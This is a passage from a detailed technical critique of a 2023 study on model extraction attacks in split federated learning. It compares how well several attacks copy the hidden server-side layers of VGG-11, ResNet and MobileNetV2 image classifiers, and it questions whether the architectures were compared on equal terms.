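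GM-ME has had little attention since. *SFL MEA*, the code repository for the 2023 study and its follow-up, lists GAN-ME and Train-ME as the best performers and uses them as the baselines for later work. This makes sense for victims that are still training, where GM-ME fails, but on a fixed MobileNetV2, GM-ME beat GAN-ME by 34 points. An older branch of the repository has the code for all five attacks, so running GM-ME on a ResNet should not take much work.

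### What if the attacker guesses the design wrong?

In all these experiments, the attacker knows the architecture of the hidden part. Li and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving the attacker a surrogate with a slightly wrong architecture. They tested only VGG-11, with N = 5, a fixed victim and 10,000 gradient queries. The "longer" surrogate has one fully connected layer too many, and the "shorter" one has one too few. The "wider" surrogate has twice the correct number of channels, and the "thinner" one has half.

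| Surrogate | Craft-ME | GAN-ME | GM-ME | Train-ME | SoftTrain-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right design | 76.67% | 80.57% | 65.77% | 90.82% | 90.57% |
| Longer | 75.05% | 75.95% | 11.41% | 90.33% | 90.43% |
| Shorter | 77.90% | 76.66% | 18.04% | 90.76% | 90.66% |
| Wider | 79.00% | 74.27% | 14.77% | 90.72% | 90.62% |
| Thinner | 74.86% | 65.69% | 14.42% | 90.10% | 90.10% |

The difference barely affects Train-ME, and Craft-ME even improves with a wider surrogate. GM-ME falls from 65.77% to between 11% and 18%, where random guessing would give 10%. The smaller number of queries had also reduced GM-ME's result the most, from 80.28% with 100,000 queries.

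The wider surrogate, with twice the channels, can compute exactly the same function as the hidden part, because the weights of its spare channels can all be zero. It could therefore have matched the gradients perfectly, but training did not find such a match. So GM-ME can fail even when the gradients contain enough information and the surrogate is large enough, because its loss is hard to minimise. Li and colleagues similarly attribute its failure at large N to the surrogate not converging.

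This means the reversal may depend on the attacker knowing the exact architecture. Nobody seems to have tested whether GM-ME is as fragile on MobileNetV2 as on VGG-11. If it is, an attacker who is wrong about one layer loses the only one of the three attacks that works well on MobileNetV2. They would have to fall back on Craft-ME and GAN-ME, which MobileNetV2 resists better, or on Train-ME if they have labelled images.

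I would not lean on that too heavily, however.

 

A client who holds fifteen of MobileNetV2's twenty units can look up the rest of the design, since Google published it. They can also tell when a guess is wrong, because the surrogate's gradients will not match the stored answers, and then try another design on their own computer without sending new queries.

### Gradient attacks on a victim that is still learning

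The second set of results is for training from scratch with ten clients. The attacker starts at epoch 160 of 200, when the victim is changing more slowly. Losses are again in points below the victims' normal accuracies of 91.89% and 93.82%. These losses are slightly too high because the attacker's artificial inputs made the victim two to three points less accurate.

| N | Attack | VGG-11 surrogate | Loss | MobileNetV2 surrogate | Loss |
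|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Craft-ME | 85.99% | 5.90 | 78.55% | 15.27 |
| 2 | GAN-ME | 85.99% | 5.90 | 77.08% | 16.74 |
| 2 | GM-ME | 53.06% | 38.83 | 31.23% | 62.59 |
| 5 | Craft-ME | 35.58% | 56.31 | 58.76% | 35.06 |
| 5 | GAN-ME | 40.03% | 51.86 | 32.49% | 61.33 |
| 5 | GM-ME | 12.13% | 79.76 | 17.81% | 76.01 |

(In their text, Li and colleagues mention an accuracy of around 86% for N = 5, but in their table that figure belongs to N = 2.)

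At N = 2, MobileNetV2 resists all three attacks better, and by a wider margin than when the victim was fixed. At N = 5 the results are mixed again, but in a different pattern. GAN-ME still does worse on MobileNetV2, while Craft-ME now does 23 points better on it. GM-ME fails on both networks, and its apparent advantage on MobileNetV2 is probably noise, because its accuracy there rises from 11.25% to 15.25% and then 17.81% as the server hides three, four and then five units, even though the task gets harder.

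Craft-ME loses 48 points on VGG-11 when the victim is still learning instead of fixed, but oddly only about two on MobileNetV2, from 61.08% to 58.76%. For VGG-11, Li and colleagues observe that GAN-ME copes better than Craft-ME with a changing victim because the generator can adjust. On MobileNetV2, however, Craft-ME copes better, by 26 points. They describe the MobileNetV2 results as "a similar trend" to those for VGG-11. This is fair in that most attacks get weaker when the server hides more units or is still learning, but it leaves out both cases at N = 5 where MobileNetV2 was clearly easier to copy.

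None of these low scores shows that a network is safe. An earlier attack scored 40.03% against VGG-11, but Li, Chen and colleagues later scored 81.25% against the same architecture with EMGAN, also without data. A better attack might raise the MobileNetV2 figures just as much.

### The dataset matters more than the architecture

Li and colleagues also varied the dataset while keeping VGG-11 and N = 5. With 1,000 labelled images, Train-ME nearly matched the victim's accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was more than 20 points below the victim's, compared with about one point below on CIFAR-10.

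Without the missing numbers for ResNet-20, we can't say exactly how this compares with the effect of architecture under Train-ME, but we can compare the two directly for the gradient attacks. The victims' accuracies differ too much for simple subtraction (VGG-11 reaches 68.64% on CIFAR-100), so the next table gives the surrogate's accuracy as a share of the victim's. The victims are fixed, N is 5 and the attacker has 100,000 queries. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, and the VGG-11 victim reached 74.62% on it.

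| Attack | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 91% | 65% | 22% | 54% |
| GAN-ME | 92% | 61% | 10% | 5% |
| GM-ME | 87% | 98% | 2% | 5% |

Switching from VGG-11 to MobileNetV2 lowers the extracted model's accuracy, as a percentage of the victim's, by roughly 26 points for Craft-ME and 31 for GAN-ME, but raises it by 11 for GM-ME. Switching from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 lowers it by 68 to 85 points for all three attacks, so the dataset has more than twice the effect of the architecture.

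Li and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the data, but the number of classes seems at least as good an explanation. All the datasets on which Train-ME nearly matched the victim have ten classes. FEMNIST consists of simple black-and-white characters, yet GAN-ME collapsed on it even more completely than on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that a generator is harder to train when it has to cover 100 classes. For Train-ME, another reason is that 1,000 images amount to 100 per class on CIFAR-10 but only ten on CIFAR-100.

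An attacker with suitable data did much better on FEMNIST, where Train-ME lost 6.9 points and SoftTrain-ME only 0.2. So a large number of classes doesn't protect a model from every attack either.

MobileNetV2's resistance also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with two hidden units, the three gradient attacks came within 1.6 points of the victim without using any of its training images. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues gave Train-ME 2% and then 20% of the training set (about 26,000 and 256,000 images) and report a gap of 10% at N = 2. The size of the final layer may be part of the reason. In the standard design, this layer has 1,280 inputs, so it needs 12,800 weights for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 1.28 million for ImageNet's thousand.

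### What "more resistant than VGG-11" refers to

Li and colleagues describe ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 as more resistant in a sentence at the end of the passage on Train-ME. That sentence summarises one attack on one dataset, with five hidden units. It omits ResNet-32, even though the attack did much worse on that network than on MobileNetV2. In their abstract and conclusion, Li and colleagues discuss the size of the hidden part but not architecture.

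The appendix shows that the claim of resistance holds for MobileNetV2 against all three gradient attacks at N = 2. At N = 5, it fails for GM-ME on a fixed victim and for Craft-ME on a victim that is still learning. The claim can't be checked for the ResNets because the paper reports no gradient attack results on them. GM-ME might copy ResNet-20 as easily as it copied MobileNetV2, or fail completely.

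## Were the networks compared on equal terms?

Li and colleagues gave the server five units of every network. But a unit can be anything from one small fully connected layer to a residual block with two convolutions, so five units of VGG-11 and five units of ResNet-20 are quite different amounts of network.

The sums below assume the standard CIFAR versions of the networks. They include only weights, not biases or the few parameters that rescale activations between layers.

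### Counting what the server keeps

In VGG-11, the last five units are two convolutions and three fully connected layers. Each convolution has 2,359,296 weights, and the fully connected layers have 529,408 in total (512 × 512, 512 × 512 and 512 × 10). The server keeps 5,248,000 of the network's 9,747,136 weights, or 54%. Four pooling steps come before the cut, so the hidden part receives only 2,048 numbers.

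In ResNet-20, the last four blocks are the last of the 32-channel blocks and all three of the 64-channel blocks. Their weights, with those of the final layer, are

- last 32-channel block: 2 × (9 × 32 × 32) = 18,432
- three 64-channel blocks: 9 × 32 × 64 + 5 × (9 × 64 × 64) = 202,752
- fully connected layer: 64 × 10 = 640

The hidden part holds 221,824 of the network's 268,336 weights, or 83%, and has nine layers, compared with five in VGG-11's hidden part. The network halves the grid's height and width only once before the cut, so the hidden part receives 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 numbers.

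ResNet-32 has five blocks at each width, so its last four blocks all have 64 channels. The server keeps 8 × 36,864 + 640 = 295,552 of 461,872 weights (64%) and receives 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers.

The hidden share of MobileNetV2's weights is less certain. Li and colleagues describe the hidden part as four "layer-blocks" and a fully connected layer, out of 20 units. Sandler and colleagues' layer list has 20 units if we count the first convolution, the seventeen blocks, a 1×1 convolution that widens the output to 1,280 channels, and the final layer. One of the four "layer-blocks" must then be that 1×1 convolution, and the other three must be among the seventeen blocks. On this reading, the server keeps 1,523,520 of 2,202,560 weights, or 69%.

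The table also counts multiplications, because a convolution on a large grid uses each of its weights many times.

| Network | Weight layers hidden | Weights hidden | Multiplications hidden, per image | Numbers at the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 11 | 5.25 million (54%) | 19.4 million (13%) | 512×2×2 = 2,048 |
| MobileNetV2 | 11 of 53 | 1.52 million (69%) | 24.2 million (27%) | 160×4×4 = 2,560 |
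| ResNet-32 | 9 of 32 | 0.30 million (64%) | 18.9 million (27%) | 64×8×8 = 4,096 |
| ResNet-20 | 9 of 20 | 0.22 million (83%) | 17.7 million (44%) | 32×16×16 = 8,192 |

*ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, supports most of these layouts. It covers how to stop the server from reconstructing clients' images, and it lists the network sizes. Its VGG-11 has 9.8 million parameters. After two convolutions the activations have the shape 128×8×8, so the client also runs the pooling step before the cut. In its ResNet-20, each extra block on the client adds 4.9 million operations. Two 16-channel convolutions on a 32×32 grid need 4.7 million, so this is the narrow CIFAR design, not one of the wider ResNets for ImageNet.

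For MobileNetV2, the same check casts doubt on what counts as a unit. Moving the cut from the second unit to the third adds 15 million operations, but the next block needs only about 5 million and the one after it about 8 million. A "unit" in that paper therefore seems to be a whole run of blocks with the same width. If Li and colleagues also cut MobileNetV2 this way in 2023, five units would cover seven blocks and 90% of the weights, and the hidden part would receive 4,096 numbers. Their count of 20 units is evidence against this, because counting each run as one unit gives only ten.

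### What the counts rule out, and what they leave open

In two comparisons, the network with more hidden weights was easier to copy, although one might expect more unknown weights to make the hidden part harder to rebuild. VGG-11 hides about 24 times as many weights as ResNet-20, and it was the easiest network to copy. MobileNetV2 hides five times as many as ResNet-32 and was also easier to copy.

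The share of weights that is hidden explains the results better, but it still doesn't explain all of them. It fits the comparison between VGG-11 (54%) and ResNet-20 (83%), but MobileNetV2 has a slightly larger share hidden than ResNet-32, and Train-ME worked much better on MobileNetV2. The number of hidden weight layers has the same problem.

How early the network is cut is a more serious candidate for explaining the differences. The grid at the cut is smallest in VGG-11 (2×2), followed by MobileNetV2 (4×4), ResNet-32 (8×8) and ResNet-20 (16×16). In every comparison Li and colleagues make for Train-ME, the network with the smaller grid was easier to copy: VGG-11 was easier than ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2, and MobileNetV2 was easier than ResNet-32. Sorting by how many numbers cross the cut gives the same order. A client whose layers output a 2×2 grid holds layers that have already reduced the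 image to something close to a classification, whereas a 16×16 grid still keeps much of the image's spatial layout.

A measure could fit these comparisons by luck. Four networks can be ordered in 24 ways, three of which agree with all three comparisons. A measure unrelated to extraction would therefore fit one time in eight, or one time in four if we also accept the reverse order. Other measures do fit, such as the number of hidden ReLUs, which is four for VGG-11, seven for MobileNetV2 and eight for each ResNet. The number of hidden weights fits in reverse.

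The main comparison is between VGG-11 and ResNet-20. ResNet-20 has skip connections, but it is also cut earlier, and its hidden part has almost twice as many layers and holds a larger share of the network's weights. We can't tell from this experiment which of these differences matters. Only the amount of computation in the hidden part is about the same for both networks, and Li and colleagues did not choose the cuts for that reason.

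### Moving the cuts to comparable places

A fairer comparison is possible because the owner can choose N separately for each network. If the server kept only three units of ResNet-20 (two blocks and the final layer), it would hide five weight layers, four ReLUs and 55% of the weights. VGG-11 at N = 5 hides the same number of weight layers and ReLUs, and 54% of the weights. The match isn't perfect, since ResNet-20 would still pass on an 8×8 grid, but it is much closer than the one in the study. Li and colleagues don't report a result for this comparison.

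One could also move VGG-11's cut. With six hidden units, VGG-11 hides 78% of its weights and sends 8,192 numbers across the cut. ResNet-20 hides 83% and sends the same amount. Li and colleagues attacked VGG-11 at N = 6, and one of their side experiments gives an idea of the result. They used the Train-ME surrogate to make slightly altered images that fool it, then counted how many also fooled the victim. They made these images in two ways. The first method changes each image in one large step, and the second takes fifty small steps towards a chosen wrong class.

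| Hidden units of VGG-11 | Share of weights hidden | Numbers at the cut | Success, one large step | Success, fifty small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 2,048 | 77.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 78% | 8,192 | 63.1% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 90% | 4,096 | 56.9% | 73.4% |
| 8 | 96% | 16,384 | 37.7% | 34.2% |

The one-step method's success fell by only about five points between N = 2 and N = 5, then by 14 when the server took one more layer. These figures aren't extraction accuracy, and the second method's results barely changed with the sixth layer. Still, VGG-11 seems to be easy to copy only when the server holds about five layers or fewer.

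The data for MobileNetV2 are better, but only for the attacks that use gradients from a fixed victim. Li and colleagues ran these attacks at every N from 2 to 5, so we can pick the settings that resemble VGG-11 at N = 5. The last three columns show how many points less accurate the surrogate is than its victim.

| Setting | Weight layers hidden | Share of weights hidden | Craft-ME | GAN-ME | GM-ME |
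|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, N = 5 | 5 | 54% | 8.4 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| MobileNetV2, N = 3 | 5 | 40% | 17.1 | 14.7 | 1.0 |
| MobileNetV2, N = 4 | 8 | 55% | 21.1 | 24.9 | 1.4 |
| MobileNetV2, N = 5 | 11 | 69% | 32.7 | 36.2 | 2.0 |

With the number of layers matched (N = 3), MobileNetV2 still loses about twice as much as VGG-11 against Craft-ME and GAN-ME, the two attacks that invent images, even though it hides a smaller share of its weights and sends a similar number of activations across the cut. But the gap between the networks is only about 9 points for Craft-ME and 8 for GAN-ME, compared with 24 and 29 at five units each. With the share of weights matched (N = 4), the gaps are 13 and 18 points. So a good part of MobileNetV2's apparent resistance to these attacks comes from where the cut was, but not all of it. The uncertainty about what counts as a unit doesn't affect the N = 3 row,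 because both ways of counting give the same three units.

There are no matching results for Train-ME, so none of this supports or refutes the claim about it. I expect the ResNet-20 gap to shrink at N = 3 as well, but I can only guess by how much.

 

The networks could also be compared at cuts the clients would accept. Clients don't want the server to reconstruct their pictures, and *ResSFL* attributes part of that danger to large activations. A CIFAR image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. VGG-11 sends fewer than that across the cut, while ResNet-20 sends more than twice as many. In the EMGAN paper, Li and colleagues apply a reconstruction limit separately to each dataset and architecture. Under that limit, ResNet-20 might well need a later cut than it had in 2023, which would leave the attacker less of the network to rebuild.

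### Size, final layers and training

The networks differ in size as well as in the cut. VGG-11 has 36 times as many weights as ResNet-20. The client's part of VGG-11 has 4.5 million weights and ends in 512 channels, while the client's part of ResNet-20 ends in 32. Someone attacking VGG-11 therefore starts with a much larger set of trained features.

The networks also end differently. Three of VGG-11's five hidden units are fully connected layers that handle at most 512 numbers each, so the attacker has only two convolutions to replace. ResNet-20 averages each channel over the grid and has a single small layer after that, so eight of its nine hidden weight layers are convolutions. A VGG-style network with an averaging step and one final layer would remove this difference. With five hidden units, it would also have four convolutions on the server instead of two.

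Differences in the victims' accuracy matter less. MobileNetV2 was about two percentage points more accurate than VGG-11, and if the ResNet victims were as accurate as those He and colleagues trained, all four are within three points of each other. A gap this small could distort a close comparison, but it can't explain why an attack works "much less" well.

Training settings could matter more. Li and colleagues trained every surrogate for 200 epochs by gradient descent with a starting learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.02. They tuned each attack's settings for the best result but describe this tuning only for VGG-11. He and colleagues originally trained residual networks with a starting rate of 0.1, while Sandler and colleagues trained MobileNet with another variant of gradient descent and a rate that shrinks by 2% per epoch.

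The small dataset makes this worse. With batches of 128, 1,000 images give eight updates per epoch, or 1,600 in 200 epochs. He and colleagues used the same batch size but trained their CIFAR networks for 64,000 updates. If a surrogate ResNet scores badly after 1,600 updates, the target may be hard to extract, or the surrogate may just need a different learning rate or more training. Nobody can tell which from the final score. A patient attacker would try several settings, so a fair comparison would use the best surrogate an attacker could get for each network.

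Li and colleagues also report the best accuracy each surrogate reached. In the EMGAN paper, they switched to reporting accuracy at the end of training, because a real attacker has no test set for picking the best epoch. Reporting the peak slightly inflates the accuracy of every surrogate, and the effect is largest for those whose accuracy fluctuates most between epochs.

Finally, the study gives one result per setting, with no repeated runs and no measure of spread. Results can vary between runs because training starts from random weights and the attacker's 1,000 images are drawn at random. The two Train-ME results for VGG-11 at N = 5 differ by 0.6 points. He and colleagues trained their 110-layer network five times on all 50,000 images and found a mean error of 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Noise of this size wouldn't produce a large gap between VGG-11 and ResNet-20. But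 we don't know whether the noise is this small for a ResNet trained on 1,000 images, and the gap between VGG-11 and MobileNetV2 may be much smaller than that between VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

### Why MobileNetV2 says little about separable convolutions

MobileNetV2 differs from VGG-11 in more than its depthwise-separable convolutions. It also has skip connections, blocks that widen their input sixfold, block outputs with no non-linear function, and a version of ReLU that caps values at 6. Any of these could affect how well a surrogate trains, so the MobileNetV2 results don't test depthwise-separable convolutions alone.

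The depthwise filters make up only 1.7% of the hidden weights the attacker has to find. Each of the three hidden blocks has 960 channels in the middle and so 9 × 960 = 8,640 depthwise weights, for a total of 25,920. Nearly all the other hidden weights are in 1×1 convolutions. The 1×1 convolution that widens the output to 1,280 channels has 27% of the hidden weights, and it sits outside the blocks and has no skip connection.

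ResNet-32 doesn't serve as a control for MobileNetV2's separable convolutions either, because MobileNetV2 is also almost five times as large and its cut comes after one more halving of the grid. Both networks have skip connections, but ResNet-32 uses standard convolutions. Train-ME worked better on MobileNetV2, so if the type of convolution were the only difference, the result would mean that separable convolutions make extraction easier.

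The N = 3 results can help separate the effect of skip connections from that of other design differences only if the hidden part of MobileNetV2 had no skip connection. This is true of the original design, whose last block has none because it goes from 160 to 320 channels. MobileNetV2's extra losses against Craft-ME and GAN-ME at N = 3 would then need another explanation. However, some CIFAR versions of the network put a skip connection around such blocks, with a 1×1 convolution on it to change the number of channels. The operation counts in Li and colleagues' *ResSFL* fit that version better than the original, so the condition is met only if they used a different one for the extraction study.

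A cleaner test would use the two versions of the first MobileNet that Howard and colleagues built, one with each kind of convolution, because neither has skip connections. The standard version has seven times as many weights, but the layers and the grid at the cut could be the same. Sandler and colleagues also built variants of MobileNetV2 to see what each part contributes. In one, they moved the skip connections from the narrow layers to the wide ones. In another, they added a non-linear function to the block outputs. Both changes reduced accuracy on ImageNet. An extraction study could attack variants like these one at a time.

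### The pair that would settle it

Li and colleagues did not test a pair of networks that differ only in skip connections, as they would need to do to isolate the effect of those connections. Such pairs have existed since 2015, when He and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR networks with and without skip connections. For example, ResNet-20 and its counterpart without skip connections have the same depth, width and number of weights. If both were cut at the same place, each would hide 221,824 weights in nine layers and send 8,192 numbers across the cut.

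Twenty layers is also a good depth for the test. At 56 layers, the plain network is clearly worse than the residual one even on the training data, so a bad surrogate might only mean that deep plain networks train poorly. At 18 layers, the two networks are about equally accurate, but the residual one learns faster, so the attacker should train both surrogates until they stop improving.

The experiment would take little compute. It needs both victims, several random draws of 1,000 images, a separately tuned learning rate for each surrogate, and a baseline that trains each complete network on the same images without the client's layers. If the plain twin were as hard to copy as ResNet-20, the difference between ResNet-20 and VGG-11 would have to come from their size, their final layers or the position of the cut.

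## What could make the hidden part of a residual network or MobileNet harder to relearn?

Li and colleagues do not explain why Train-ME worked less well on ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 than on VGG-11. The unequal cuts may account for much of the difference. If the networks' design also matters, there are at least five possible reasons. A good explanation should also fit the findings that Train-ME did much worse on ResNet-32 than on MobileNetV2 and that gradient matching (GM-ME) copied a fixed MobileNetV2 better than a fixed VGG-11.

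### Unfinished features at the cut

The attacker's new layers take the activations at the cut as input. If these activations already separate cats from dogs, the new layers have little left to learn. Residual networks might separate the two at a later layer than plain networks do, because each residual block only adds a correction to its input.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give a mathematical reason to expect gradual corrections. If a block turns h into h + F(h) and F(h) is small, then

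L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·∂L/∂h

Training lowers the loss L, so it pushes each block's correction F(h) to point against the gradient of L with respect to h. Each block therefore acts like one step of gradient descent, applied to the activations instead of the weights. In a 110-layer relative of ResNet-20, the corrections did point against the gradient, most clearly in the later blocks. When Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the network's classifier after each block of the last stage (a run of blocks with the same width), accuracy rose very gradually with each block.

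Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, describe the same structure as a collection of paths. Two blocks in a row compute

y = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

so the data can pass through both blocks, either one or neither. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, which makes 512 in ResNet-20 and 16 in the part that the server keeps. Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer network and saw almost no change in accuracy, apart from a modest drop at the blocks that shrink the grid. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy to chance.

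But if each late block makes only a small correction, an attacker should also lose little accuracy by replacing it badly. The loss depends on how many blocks the server hides and which ones. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks raised the error from about 6% to about 20%, and deleting 20 caused a severe drop in accuracy. The server hides four of ResNet-20's nine blocks, a larger share than 20 of 54. One of the four is the block that goes from 32 to 64 channels, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the layers between stages are mainly responsible for forming new features.

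*Linear probes* measure more directly how finished the features are. A researcher freezes the network, trains a single linear layer on the activations at some depth and records its accuracy. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues did this in *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) for VGGs and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of a network's layers needed for the probe to reach 95% of the final accuracy, for networks with a quarter, all and twice the usual number of channels.

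| Network | Quarter width | Usual width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| VGG-19 | 42% | 37% | 37% |
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 72% | 72% |
| ResNet-34 | 68% | 59% | 68% |

The VGGs needed at most half of their layers, while the ResNets needed at least 59%. In the 2023 extraction study, the client held 55% of the layers of VGG-11 (6 of 11) and ResNet-20 (11 of 20). If these percentages carry over, the client's features were nearly finished in VGG-11 but not in ResNet-20. ResNet-20 has only 16 to 64 channels, so the closest matches to it are the quarter-width ResNets, which needed 68% and 83% of their layers.

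ResNet-32 fits this explanation less well. Its client holds 23 of the 32 layers (72%), including the step from 32 to 64 channels, so the hidden blocks should only refine features that are already good. Yet Train-ME did much worse on this network than on MobileNetV2. One possible reason is that Masarczyk and colleagues trained their probes on the full training set, while the attacker had 1,000 images.

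Another measurement suggests a less sharp difference between the architectures. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured how tightly images of the same class cluster after each layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18. In most of their networks, including those for CIFAR-10, the clusters tightened through the early layers, then stayed about as tight, while the angles between classes kept improving through the last layer. But they used only training images, and an attacker needs features that also work on new images.

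### A close fit between early and late layers

Training adjusts all the layers together, so late layers may come to depend on peculiarities of the early ones. Someone who keeps the early layers and trains new late ones might then never find an equally good combination, even with plenty of data.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, ran what amounts to Train-ME with all of the victim's data. They trained an eight-layer plain network on about 645,000 images from 500 ImageNet classes, and it reached 62.5% accuracy. They then froze its first n layers, gave the rest new random weights and trained those on the same images. The network recovered its full accuracy with one or two frozen layers. Accuracy was lower with three, lowest with four or five, and nearly recovered with six or seven. They attribute the dip to "fragile co-adapted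 features" in neighbouring layers, which the upper layers could not relearn on their own.

The dip disappeared when they also let the copied layers keep training. A client could do the same with its own copy of the early layers. If a close fit is what protects ResNet-20, this should improve the attack, although training more layers on 1,000 images could also lead to overfitting.

However, co-adaptation explains the ranking poorly, because it was found in a plain network. VGG-11 is also a plain network cut near the middle, and its surrogate lost only about one point. Nothing in this experiment suggests that layers fit together more closely in residual networks, and the deletions by Veit and colleagues suggest that they fit more loosely.

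Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) provide better support in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*. They took trained networks and reset one layer at a time to its initial random weights. In VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, resetting an early layer did a lot of damage, while resetting a late one did little. In ResNets, the sensitive blocks were spread across the network, and the pattern within each stage resembled that of a whole VGG. The other blocks were fairly robust, as these CIFAR-10 error rates show. The last three columns leave out the first block of each stage.

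| Network | Normal | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen at random weights | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |

The server's part of ResNet-20 includes the first block of a stage, while the two hidden convolutions of VGG-11 are among the late layers that tolerate a reset. This fits the ranking of the two networks. But the client holds the first block of ResNet-32's last stage, so this explanation has the same problem with that network as the one about unfinished features.

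Resetting or deleting a layer also differs from what an attacker does. The researchers leave all the other layers unchanged, so the altered layer has to work with the original layers around it. An attacker trains all the layers after the cut together, so the new layers only have to work with the client's part.

Two experiments by Masarczyk and colleagues give opposite impressions of whether VGG-19 needs its late layers. When they reset the late layers as a group, accuracy fell significantly. When they trained shorter versions of the network from scratch, accuracy stayed about the same until they had cut into the early layers that build the features. The second experiment is the better guide for an attacker who retrains.

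### Redundant layers at the end of VGG-11

The ranking may reflect a weakness of VGG-11 more than any strength of the other networks. If VGG-11's last layers do almost nothing, a rough replacement is enough.

This explanation has the most direct support. Besides training shorter networks, Masarczyk and colleagues exchanged parts between two versions of a VGG-19. They trained it on five CIFAR-10 classes, saved a copy, and continued training on the other five. When they replaced the saved copy's late layers with those from after the second round, it classified the first five classes with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 92.04% before the exchange. Replacing its early layers instead reduced accuracy to 50.66%. The replacement late layers had started from the saved ones, so this experiment doesn't test an independently trained replacement. Train-ME on VGG-11 does, and there even a surrogate with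 one layer too few came within 0.1 points of the correct design.

If the late layers of a VGG are redundant, it is probably because Simonyan and Zisserman designed the network for much larger images. Each convolution widens an activation's *receptive field*, the window of pixels that can influence it. Once this window is larger than the image, further layers can't bring in any more surrounding pixels. In VGG-16, the seventh convolution is the first with a window wider than a CIFAR image (40 pixels against 32). According to *Size Matters* (2021), a probe on the eighth convolution already matches the accuracy of the whole network. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) describes the layers of VGG-16 from the eighth onwards as "unproductive" and links such layers to a mismatch between the network and the size of its images.

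The same calculation for the networks in the extraction study gives the following windows:

| Network | Window at the cut | Window at the last hidden convolution |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70 pixels | 134 pixels |
| ResNet-20 | 29 pixels | 81 pixels |
| ResNet-32 | 73 pixels | 137 pixels |

An activation at VGG-11's cut can depend on the whole image, but none at ResNet-20's cut can, so the new layers in a ResNet-20 surrogate still have to combine distant parts of the image. In ResNet-32, an activation at the cut can also depend on the whole image, but the skip connections carry along information that has passed through fewer convolutions and so comes from smaller areas. ResNet-32's later blocks may therefore still contribute.

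If image size causes the redundancy, skip connections alone shouldn't prevent it, and the evidence is consistent with this. *Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on 32×32 CIFAR-10 images has runs of layers whose activations vary in unusually few directions, a sign that these layers contribute little. By contrast, *Size Matters* shows that probe accuracy kept improving up to the final block in a ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10.

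Redundancy could also explain the order of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-32. Kaiming He and colleagues designed their CIFAR ResNets for 32×32 images, while MobileNetV2, like VGG-11, was originally an ImageNet network. Li and colleagues adapted MobileNetV2 to the smaller images, so it may have kept some redundant layers, but perhaps fewer than VGG-11.

The CIFAR-100 results don't fit this explanation well. Masarczyk and colleagues' VGG-19 needed only one more layer on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 to reach 95% of its final accuracy, so most of its late layers were still redundant. Yet Train-ME on VGG-11 lost more than 20 points on CIFAR-100. Redundant layers make the attack possible, but ten images per class may still be too few to train the replacement.

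### Layers that need more data

A surrogate could also fail because its layers learn poorly from 1,000 images. ResNet-20's layers are narrow, with at most 64 channels, and MobileNetV2's convolutions are mostly depthwise-separable. If these layers need more examples than wide standard convolutions, the attacker's accuracy should rise steeply with more data, and a complete ResNet-20 or MobileNetV2 trained on the same 1,000 images should also do badly.

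The hidden part of ResNet-20 could be harder to relearn because it has far fewer weights than that of VGG-11. Fewer unknown weights would ordinarily require fewer examples, but large networks are often easier to train than their size suggests, because many different settings of the weights work. The probes of Masarczyk and colleagues give this explanation some support, since all four networks needed more layers at a quarter of the usual width than at the usual width. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the upper layers of fully connected networks became more robust to a reset as the networks got wider. Both results concern networks trained on full datasets, so they show that narrow networks have less spare capacity but not that they need more data.

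In a direct test of width on VGG-11, halving the number of channels in the surrogate barely affected Train-ME. But even the thinner version had 256 channels in its convolutions, four times as many as ResNet-20's widest layers.

More data certainly helps when the server hides a lot. Li and colleagues also ran Train-ME with 5,000 images, on victims trained from scratch:

| Attack on VGG-11 | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
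|---|---|---|
| Train-ME, N = 5 | 90.82% | 89.86% |
| Train-ME, N = 8 | 70.28% | 78.64% |
| Complete network, without the client's layers | 49.64% | 72.63% |

The extra images added about eight points with eight hidden units but none with five, presumably because the attack was already close to the victim's accuracy. ResNet-20 at N = 5 may resemble VGG-11 at N = 8, where the attacker has a lot left to learn and too few images to learn it from. If so, the shortage of data would matter because of what is missing at the cut, regardless of layer type.

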